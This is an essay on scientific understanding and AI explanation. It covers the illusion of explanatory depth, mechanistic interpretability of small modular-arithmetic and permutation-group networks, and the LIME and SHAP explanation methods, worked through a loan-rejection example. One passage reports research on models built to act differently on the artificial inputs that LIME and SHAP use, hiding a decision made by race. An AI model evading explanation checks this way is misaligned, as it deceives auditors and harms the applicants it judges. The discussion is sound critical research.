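The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, 16 graduate students at Yale rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood a long list of devices and other things, including a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter. The students then wrote the fullest explanation they could of how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a harder question about each of these devices, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation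 and rated once more how well they had understood each device at the start.

Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found the same pattern among undergraduates at Yale and at a less selective university. Ratings fell much less, if at all, when they asked people about the capitals of countries, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. So the drop doesn't seem to be just the effect of taking a hard test, and people seem to misjudge their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts.

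Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people overestimate how well they understand devices partly because they can see some of the parts. When a device is in front of them, they can often work out what its visible parts do, and they mistake this for being able to explain the device from memory. People were most overconfident about devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts.

Researchers have found the same drop in confidence in other areas. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that Americans gave lower ratings to their understanding of policies, such as a carbon trading scheme, after trying to explain how the policies would work. Their political views also became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021 with more than 1,000 people. Participants' ratings of their understanding fell again, but their political views did not become more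 moderate.

All these studies measured what people said about their own understanding. In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested understanding directly by asking people where the chain, pedals and frame of a bicycle go. Many people, including some cyclists, made serious mistakes. One common mistake was to run the chain around both the front and back wheels.

### Asking what would happen

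Someone who has drawn a bicycle like this may be satisfied with it until you ask her what would happen if the rider turned the handlebars. The front wheel would need to turn, but the chain would hold it in line with the back wheel, so the rider couldn't steer. She can work this out from her own drawing, and then she knows the drawing is wrong.

If you ask her instead whether she understands bicycles, she can only report her opinion of her own understanding, and Rozenblit and Keil showed that such opinions are a poor guide to what people actually understand. To answer a what-if question, she has to use her account. If she has only memorised it, she will do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones, like the students who could recite Newton's law. Her answers are also about the world, so other people can check them in a way they can't check a feeling. A wrong answer often shows which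 part of her account is at fault.

Asking for an explanation helps too, and doing so was enough to lower the ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's study. But a fluent speaker can use the right terms in an explanation and still have the same gaps in their understanding. The inquirer who learned about the tides from an expert could repeat his sentence about the Moon's gravity perfectly. To answer how many high tides there would be in a day, she would have to know what the Moon's gravity does to the water on the far side of the Earth.

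How well the test works depends on the choice of questions. If a teacher asks only about carbon dioxide in 25 litres, a student who takes the ideal gas law to be exact will get almost everything right. To find the error, the teacher also has to ask about the gas in half a litre. Someone testing her own understanding is also unlikely to think of the questions that would expose her mistakes, but she can at least write down her answer before checking it against the bicycle.

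## What does explaining a model's behaviour add to predicting it?

Researchers can check their answers to what-if questions about a neural network more easily than a cyclist can check her answers about a bicycle, because they can change any number inside the network and run it again. This works best with networks small enough for a person to follow a whole calculation.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Given 100 and 50, the network should answer 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. A fully trained network gets nearly all of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions right. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can therefore predict its answers without knowing how the network reaches them.

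### Adding on a circle

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. Nobody has to subtract 12, because the hour hand starts a new circle when it passes the top of the clock. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds in much the same way, on circles with 113 marks instead of 12.

The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. It represents the number a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times you go round the circle as you count from 0 to 113. One of the frequencies in this network is 14, so adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°. With full turns removed, 100 lands at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°.

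Next, the network combines the two positions using the formula cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. This gives the position at the sum of the two angles, which is 210.3°. The number 37 has the same position because it is 113 steps from 150, which is exactly 14 full turns.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a+b−c)) and picks the answer with the highest score. The cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer and smaller for every other c, but sometimes only slightly. On this circle, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so 45 is almost at the same point as the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the cosines for five frequencies. These are the scores for 100 + 50 if all five count equally (in the real network their weights differ somewhat).

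| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

After 37, the highest-scoring answers are 53 and 21, both at about 2.6. Someone who knows only that the network gives the right remainder would not know which wrong answers score highest, or that 45 would nearly tie with 37 if the network lost every frequency but 14.

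### Taking frequencies away

The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. But a network can contain a pattern without using it. The first layer of this network, for example, contains a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use. Nanda and colleagues therefore intervened on the network and measured its *loss*, which rises as the network's confidence in the right answer falls.

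When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons (its small computing units) with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Finally, they removed the ten signals, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that carry the neurons' results onward according to the account. The loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

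So the 5% that the account leaves out isn't a difference-maker, in Strevens's sense, for the right answer. The network even does better without it. The account is thus an idealization that describes a slightly better network than the real one. The omission doesn't matter if we want to know why the answer is 37, but it would if we wanted to know why the network is a little less confident about some sums than others.

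The account also explains a delayed improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the questions. It soon got all of these right, but it kept failing on the other 70% until, after roughly 10,000 passes through the training questions, it rather suddenly began to get those right too, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Someone who watched only the answers would have seen no progress for thousands of passes. But by tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see the circular method forming from about pass 1,400 onwards. The sudden improvement came at the end, when the network shed the answers it had memorised. The researchers concede that they couldn't have predicted when this would happen.

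Researchers still build on this account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same kind of periodic features, combined by the same formulas, in a network that adds numbers shown as images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the account to redesign the network in a way that a list of correct answers wouldn't suggest. The redesign forces the network to work with circles, which is meant to make it skip the memorising stage.

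### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can do this kind of addition without adding angles. They trained two very similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One could adjust its *attention*, the part of the network that controls how much each input contributes, which gave it an easy way to multiply signals from the two inputs. It added angles, a method they call the Clock. In the other network they fixed the attention, and it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

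The Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers it is adding. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, at the other end of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which thin slice of the circle, like a slice of pizza, contains the midpoint.

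According to the summary in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the two accounts differ in how the inputs are combined. The Clock has to multiply the inputs' coordinates, while the Pizza only adds them.

The Pizza works poorly when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre whatever their sum is. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. The Pizza network's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On the circle with frequency 44, two numbers that differ by 2 are 29/59 of a turn apart, so the factor is only about 0.03. On the circle with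 frequency 17, the same happens to numbers that differ by 26 or 33. The network as a whole still works because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but one circle. The Pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the formula implies. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4%. The Clock network got everything right with three circles, and its accuracy with one didn't depend on the difference between the numbers.

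Before anyone deleted anything, both networks gave the same answers to all 3,481 questions. We therefore can't tell which method a network uses from its answers alone, or from a loose fit to the scores. For a single circle of the Pizza network, the Clock formula accounts for about 75% of the variation in the scores, and the Pizza formula accounts for 99%. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza formula might have been satisfied with 75%. Many networks also seem to use neither method in a pure form. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and about a tenth or fewer of those with two to four layers did.

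But outward behaviour includes more than the final answers. The Pizza network is less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which helped lead Zhong and colleagues to its method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should make more use of such evidence by looking for edge cases and patterns of failure typical of a particular method.

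### One method or two?

Whether these count as two methods depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 59. Each remainder leaves a list of evenly spaced candidates, and only one number is on all three lists. The frequencies work in a similar way. For the sum of 100 and 50, frequency 14 leaves near-ties between 37, 45, 29 and other numbers about eight apart, and the other frequencies rule out the wrong ones.

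At this level, the Clock and the Pizza are the same. The shared description is enough to explain why the network in the earlier example doesn't answer 45, but to predict what will happen when we delete a circle, we also need to know how the network combines the two inputs.

Because researchers can divide up some networks in several ways, Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has one true breakdown into parts. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these levels is the only real one. Which level is best depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change.

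Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a stricter view and define a mechanistic explanation by four conditions. It must be *model-level*, or about the network itself and not the software around it. It must be *ontic*, so the things it mentions must exist in the network and not just be useful fictions. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing the steps from input to output without gaps. It must also be *falsifiable*.

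They also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. An account in which the Pizza network adds angles would get every answer right and so be perfectly faithful in the first sense, but it would fail in the second, which is the sense that matters for understanding the network.

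The demand for real entities is hard to reconcile with what philosophers have found about idealization. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that may use idealizations or abstractions that don't correspond directly to reality. But they cite the network studied by Nanda and colleagues as one that has learned a genuine algorithm, and the five pure waves that Nanda and colleagues use to explain it are an idealization. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own statement that faithfulness comes in degrees offers the best way to reconcile the two. They add that a researcher has to choose how precise an explanation should be, and that a crude intervention needs less precision than a guarantee about the network's performance. This brings them closer to Williams and colleagues, though they still hold that each network has a single ideal explanation that researchers are trying to approach.

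### Shuffling five objects

Later researchers mostly refined the first explanation for addition, but a similar task led to an open dispute. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a *group*. (The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group if we add them and take the remainder after dividing by 113.) Researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer to take two rearrangements and name the result.

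In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the account of addition to groups. One can represent each rearrangement as a square grid of numbers, called a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

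Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. On their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, one neuron helps determine whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The neuron has a number for each place, say 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the place where the first rearrangement puts that object, and subtracts the number for the place from which the second rearrangement moves an object to place 5. If the two places are the same, the difference is zero. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

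This account led to a surprising prediction. The neurons in these networks turn every negative total into zero, so a zero can mean either that the numbers cancelled or that their total was negative. If Stander and colleagues were right, keeping the size of negative totals and dropping only the minus sign should make the network do better. When they made this change in 128 networks, all the answers were right and the loss fell. They say Chughtai and colleagues' account doesn't predict this, while most of the evidence for it fits Stander and colleagues' account equally well.

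Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the same changes to a network for which they knew the coset account couldn't be right, and the results went in the same direction. So although a failed intervention can count heavily against an explanation, a successful one supports it less than it seems to, because a rival explanation may predict the same result.

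Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but not worked out how the neurons combine. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a fixed set of arrows, and the network has at least one neuron for every pair of arrows. The simplest set has five arrows and needs 25 neurons. This solved a puzzle in Chughtai and colleagues' results by explaining why networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The rarer type needs at least ten arrows, and so at least 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues tried to turn their account into a proof of each network's accuracy, and claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained.

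Researchers still use these networks. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, takes its task, network and training method from Stander and colleagues.

### Understanding with the wrong mechanism

If the network doesn't multiply matrices, Chughtai and colleagues understood it at most in part. They were right that each neuron works with a single type of matrix. They were also right that the network's scores follow a quantity computed from the matrices, so their account predicts roughly which wrong rearrangements will score highest. But they couldn't have said what a given neuron does, or what would happen if it stopped discarding negative totals.

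On Kvanvig's view, a false core claim rules out understanding of the subject, and the claim that the network multiplies matrices was surely core. Gordon could narrow the subject, as she did for Copernicus, and say that the researchers understood what the network computes but not how. That is fair, but they were trying to explain how. Ross would credit them with the true parts of their account. This also seems right, but, like the phlogiston chemists, they could not tell at the time which parts were true.

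Wu and colleagues make a milder criticism, that Chughtai and colleagues left the neurons' work as a black box. This makes the account sound incomplete rather than false. But someone who takes "the network multiplies the matrices" as a claim about its actual steps, as Stander and colleagues do, will look for the product inside the network and not find it. Stander and colleagues claimed to have reverse-engineered the network completely, but their account had gaps too. Many different sets of weights would fit their description of the neurons, and some of those would give wrong answers.

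### Is reliable prediction enough?

Nobody in this dispute was ever wrong about the networks' answers. Someone could take that as a reason to rely on predictions and not seek explanations. *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019), a blog post, describes the view that only prediction really matters in science. The philosopher Juan Durán defends a more careful position about computer models, which he calls computational reliabilism. He holds that we can be justified in trusting a model's results, even if nobody can follow its workings, when we have good evidence that the process producing them is reliable. Such evidence includes tests against known cases and a record of past success.

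Some interpretability researchers have also lowered their ambitions. Nanda has more recently argued that researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with practical problems, rather than by how completely they reverse-engineer a network. He denies that a full explanation is always worth the effort, but he doesn't claim that prediction is enough.

Durán's position is hard to fault for the addition networks as they stand. A computer can check all 12,769 questions in moments, and after that no explanation could make anyone more certain of the answers. The memorising stage is no problem for the position either. A network at that stage answers all its training questions correctly and gets most of the others wrong, but a tester can discover this by testing it on some new questions.

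The physicist David Deutsch, whom the blog post cites, gives the standard reply. An oracle like Heidari and Mohseni's could predict that an engineer's bridge would collapse, but it couldn't explain why or show her how to improve the design. With an explanation, she can also work out under what conditions a bridge that has stood so far would fall.

Suppose an engineer wants to save memory by keeping only one circle in each of Zhong and colleagues' two networks. Judging by their records, which are identical, she has no reason to expect different results. If she knows that one of them is a Pizza and that she is keeping frequency 17, she can predict that it will fail on pairs of numbers that differ by 26 or 33, and that the Clock network won't have this weakness.

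A reliabilist could answer that the engineer should simply test the smaller network on all 3,481 questions, and that would work. But nobody can put every possible question to a large language model, so a tester has to decide where to look, and an explanation, if researchers can find one, can suggest where. The explanation has to be correct, though. If the engineer believed that the Pizza network was a Clock, she would see no reason to test numbers that differ by 26, and she might be more confident than someone with no explanation.

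People can also learn where a pattern fails without tracing every step inside the network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a theory that predicts averages and other summary quantities of a network and its training, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule. They want the theory to be explicit about when it breaks down. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The engineer might use such a theory to predict how quickly a larger network will learn to add, but she probably could not use it to predict which sums her smaller network will get wrong.

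How much explanation someone needs depends on how much harm an error would do. The blog post quotes Elizabeth Holm, who accepts black boxes where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, as in targeted advertising. An advertiser who never changes a system and can tolerate its mistakes may need only its record. An engineer who wants to alter a system, or use it on questions unlike those in her tests, has to predict what it will do in conditions the record doesn't cover.

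## Are simplified explanations of AI decisions useful or misleading?

Researchers could reverse-engineer the addition networks because those networks are small. A bank that uses a large network to decide on loans usually can't do this. It can still produce a post-hoc explanation, which only requires feeding inputs to the network and recording the outputs.

A simplified explanation is easier to judge if we already know how the model works. Suppose a bank's model rejects any applicant who owes more than half of her yearly income, or who lives in a certain postcode and earns less than 30,000. It accepts everyone else. Nadia earns 28,000, owes 16,000 and lives in that postcode, so both rules apply to her. The bank turns her down, and she asks why.

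### A linear formula for one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the other features are. LIME weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls, so closer copies count for more. It picks the formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, and limits the number of features so that a person can read it.

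We can do this for Nadia by swapping some of her details for those of an applicant the bank accepted, who owes 10,000, earns 40,000 and lives elsewhere. That gives eight possible copies. Let 1 stand for rejection and 0 for acceptance, and suppose each swap halves a copy's weight. The best formula then starts at −0.30 and adds 0.89 for Nadia's income, 0.22 for her debt and 0.22 for her postcode. Apart from rounding, it gives these scores.

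| Details kept from Nadia | Bank's model | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and postcode | 1 | 1.04 |
| Income and debt | 1 | 0.81 |
| Income and postcode | 1 | 0.81 |
| Income only | 0 | 0.59 |
| Debt and postcode | 0 | 0.15 |
| Debt only | 0 | −0.07 |
| Postcode only | 0 | −0.07 |
| None | 0 | −0.30 |

If we count any score above 0.5 as a rejection, the formula matches the model on seven of the eight copies. It is wrong about the one that keeps only Nadia's income, because her income leads to rejection only in combination with her debt or her postcode, and a linear formula can't express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, but they say LIME can estimate how good the fit is and show this to the user.

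### Sharing out the credit

The other leading method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, partly to unify LIME with several similar methods. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) explains that both methods produce a weighted sum of features, but LIME finds the weights by fitting a line, while SHAP takes them from game theory. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work fairly among the people who did it.

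Applying the rule to Nadia means starting with the accepted applicant and replacing her details with Nadia's one at a time. The detail that changes the decision to rejection gets the credit. Income does this in four of the six possible orders, debt in one and postcode in one, so income gets two thirds of the credit and the others get a sixth each.

According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Lundberg and Lee showed that only one division of this additive kind has three attractive properties: the credits add up to the result, a missing feature gets none, and a feature's credit never falls when its contribution rises. But the exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, since 30 features have more than a billion combinations. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation assumes independent features and a linear model. Neither assumption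 holds for the bank, where applicants who earn more can usually borrow more.

The credits also depend on whom we compare Nadia with. If the accepted applicant earns 29,000 instead of 40,000, Nadia's income gets no credit, and her debt and postcode get half each. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares Nadia with someone much better paid, and the second with someone who earns about the same. In practice, SHAP averages over many comparison applicants, but somebody still has to choose them.

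### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simplified explanations of a model "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

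The more important problem, according to Rudin, is that a stand-in can make almost the same predictions as the model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation such as "because he is black" could then predict the scores well but be false about how the program computes them. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

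She recommends models that people can read in the first place. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life should first have to prove that no readable model is about as accurate. Nadia's bank could follow this advice at once by publishing its two rules. The advice is harder to follow for tasks such as translation and image recognition, where many developers believe large networks are much more accurate.

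Her first argument is weaker than it seems. It shows that a simplified explanation is wrong in some cases, but so is the ideal gas law, and LIME's formula is wrong about one altered copy of Nadia, not about Nadia herself. The second argument is stronger because it would still hold if the explanation agreed more closely with the model, as the Pizza network shows.

### The defence from idealization

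Philosophers who think we can understand things through partly false accounts have an obvious reply to Rudin. Páez (2020) gives one version in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He thinks a true causal explanation of an opaque network's decision is out of reach, so researchers should aim for understanding, which he believes doesn't require every part of an account to be true. His example is an underground map, which distorts distances but shows the right lines, stations and interchanges.

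Páez sets three conditions for a good stand-in model, meaning a simpler model used to explain the original. It must fit the original closely enough, its users must learn where it stops being reliable, and its intended users must be able to understand it. A doctor with two minutes may need a different stand-in from a software developer with a week. Páez complains that researchers have hardly measured how long people take to understand such models.

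Páez doubts that methods like LIME, which only relate inputs to outputs, give the kind of understanding researchers should want. He argues that a person can form only weak generalisations by changing inputs and watching the results. To reason properly about what would happen if the inputs were different, she needs some grasp of how the model works as a whole. Nadia might discover by trying different figures that paying off her debt wouldn't help, but she wouldn't know why, or what to try next. Páez's claim that true explanations are impossible in principle now looks too strong, since researchers have traced the computations of small networks, but it is still fairly accurate for a bank whose network is very large.

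Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME against what he calls the *rationalization objection*. According to this objection, an explanation model probably gives no significant understanding if it computes something quite different from the network and doesn't reproduce the network's decisions perfectly. LIME's explanation models have both faults, so the conclusion is that LIME gives no significant understanding.

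Fleisher grants both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because successful scientific models have them too. For example, vampire bats share blood with neighbours who failed to feed. Biologists explain this by treating the bats as players in a repeated two-player game, within an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats don't live like this, but the model shows how sharing can benefit the bats that share in the long run. Fleisher concludes that an explanation can provide adequate understanding without perfect fidelity to the AI model or an algorithm similar to the model's.

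Fleisher then looks for signs that LIME's distortions are idealizations and not just errors. LIME's formula is simple enough to calculate with pen and paper. LIME also marks what doesn't matter, for example by greying out the parts of a photograph that had no important effect, much as Strevens's physicist sets the attraction between gas molecules to zero. It focuses on one pattern, the effect of small changes, because an applicant can earn a little extra more easily than she can transform her finances. Fleisher admits that a mistake can also make a model simpler, so these signs count in a model's favour only if it predicts well and has the other virtues of a good scientific model.

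This answers the objection that such explanations could never work, but it doesn't show that LIME greys out the right parts of the photograph. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP may rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be fairly rare at the moment.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use LIME's explanations to spot a bad model. They deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

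In another test, people without training in machine learning compared two programs that classified texts as Christian or atheist. On the standard test, the first program got 94.0% right and the second 88.6%, but on newly collected web pages, the first got 57.3% right and the second 69.0%. The first program relied on accidental features of the original texts, such as the word "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheist ones. People who saw which words had influenced each program were good at picking the one that did better on the new pages, despite its lower score on the standard test.

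Both tests show that a rough explanation can be enough to find a serious fault. The students could distrust the wolf detector once they learned that it used the snow, without knowing how. But LIME's inventors ran the tests, and the faults were easy to recognise. The same students also answered before and after seeing the explanations, so a second look at the photographs may have helped some of them. The tests didn't measure whether anyone could predict the model's answer to a new photograph, or work out how to change an answer, which is what Nadia wants. Finding faults may be the more common use, though. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting, and don't show them to the people affected.

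### When is a distortion a good one?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, but argues that a simplification intended as a good idealization can fail to be one. Her example is the Dutch national health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The simplification was deliberate, like the ideal gas law, but it put too much of the blame on farmers, and the institute later dropped it.

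Sullivan proposes evaluating an explanation method in four stages. In the first, researchers should state the method's *purpose*, such as helping people understand the model, detect bias, or find out how to get a different decision, which philosophers call *recourse*. The second concerns the *idealization practice*, meaning how the method distorts the model and why those distortions are thought to be harmless. Sullivan adopts Strevens's practice of distorting only what makes no difference as her working hypothesis, because explanation methods seem designed to do something similar.

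At the third stage, researchers turn the ideals behind the practice, such as simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference, into rules that a method can satisfy or break. The last stage is presenting the explanation to users. A physicist generally knows where the ideal gas law stops working, but a loan applicant may not know that she is looking at an approximation. A method can fail at any stage, or because the stages don't fit together.

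Sullivan suggests two main tests for the third stage. The first, *map*, requires the explanation model e to give the same output as the black-box model b for every input x, so e(x) = b(x). The second, *elimination*, concerns a single decision. If X is all the features of an input and Y is any set of them that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then removing Y must not change the model's decision, so b(X − Y) = b(X). A weaker version of either test requires only that the method pass with a probability above some threshold.

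Neither LIME nor SHAP satisfies map, because neither agrees perfectly with the original model. Sullivan cites a 2019 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method reached at most about 85% agreement and LIME often did worse. Agreement can be higher. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), LIME's fidelity scores for neural networks on six datasets ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, which still falls short of map. Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low to show that an explanation has found what caused the decision. Satisfying map wouldn't be enough to show this either, for the reason Rudin gives about race.

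The evidence on elimination is less direct, since Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests it. She relies partly on work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who in 2020 built models that hid their most important feature from LIME and SHAP. Both methods use artificial inputs, so a dishonest lender could have its model decide by race for real applicants and by something innocent for the artificial ones. Other researchers found that tiny changes to an input could greatly alter an explanation. These results show that the methods don't pass elimination reliably, but not how often they fail when nobody is trying to fool them.

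Fleisher could also object to Sullivan's standard. Her tests come from Strevens, whereas Fleisher follows Potochnik, who allows distortions of difference-makers too. Sullivan accepts that a method that fails by one standard may succeed by another, but she requires its defenders to say which standard they mean and justify it, which they have mostly not done so far.

### What Nadia needs to know

Nadia's case shows that whether a simplified explanation is useful or misleading depends on its purpose. Suppose the bank tells her, "We turned you down because your debt is more than half your income." This explanation treats her postcode as irrelevant. We can test it by elimination, replacing her postcode with the accepted applicant's and keeping her other details. The model still rejects her, so the explanation passes. But if she pays off all 16,000, the model will reject her again under the other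 rule.

| Explanation | Passes elimination? | What happens if Nadia acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Her debt exceeds half her income | Yes | She pays off the debt and the bank still rejects her |
| She lives in the postcode and earns under 30,000 | Yes | She moves, or earns 30,000, and the bank still rejects her |
| Her income | No | She earns 32,000 and the bank accepts her |

The first two explanations pass the test because either rule is enough for a rejection. Each gives Nadia a true reason for the rejection, but neither shows her how to reverse it. Her income alone fails the test because the model would accept someone with the same income who owed 10,000 and lived elsewhere. Yet income is the only one of the three details she could change on its own to get the loan. If her income rose to 32,000, her debt would be exactly half of it, and the postcode rule would no longer apply. Elimination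 tests whether the features named in an explanation are enough to produce the decision, but for recourse Nadia needs to know whether changing those features is enough to reverse it.

"Earn 32,000" is therefore good advice, but it leaves out that the bank counts her postcode against her. That is the fact she most needs if she wants to challenge the decision as unfair. The advice would also mislead an inspector checking whether the bank discriminates between neighbourhoods. Sullivan makes the same point about race and gender, which may be the main reason for a decision but can't appear in advice about what to change. She suggests presenting such advice as a recommendation, so that nobody mistakes it for an account of why the model made the decision.

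Advice also depends on facts that the model doesn't contain. Suppose Nadia can raise her income to 32,000 only by borrowing 5,000 for a training course. Her debt would then be 21,000, well over half her income, and the bank would reject her again. An explanation that treats income and debt as independent may describe the model correctly and still be bad advice. Sullivan holds that an explanation can serve both purposes only if it is right about both the model and connections outside it, such as the one between Nadia's income and her debt, which is much harder.

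As one remedy, Sullivan considers combining LIME, SHAP and a list of changes that would reverse the decision, so that each makes up for what the others leave out. A deception designed for one method is also less likely to work on all of them. But someone has to decide what to do when the methods disagree, and research suggests that several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks the combination may suit engineers checking a model better than members of the public. For Nadia, hearing both rules would be enough. If the bank used a real network, it might not be able to state them, in which case it should at least say what its explanation is for.

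### Understanding the world through a model

If the bank did publish its rules, Nadia would understand the model completely, but she still wouldn't know whether living in that postcode makes anyone less likely to repay a loan. The developers may have trained the model on records in which few people from the area repaid, perhaps because a local factory had closed that year. To find out, she would have to study the people who live there rather than the model.

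Scientists who use a neural network to learn about a disease or an earthquake train it until its predictions are reliable, explain how it makes them, and take the explanation as evidence of how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the last step doesn't follow. To check reliability, scientists compare the model's predictions with what happens. To check faithfulness, they compare the explanation with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. The argument therefore applies even to a perfectly accurate account of a circuit in the model.

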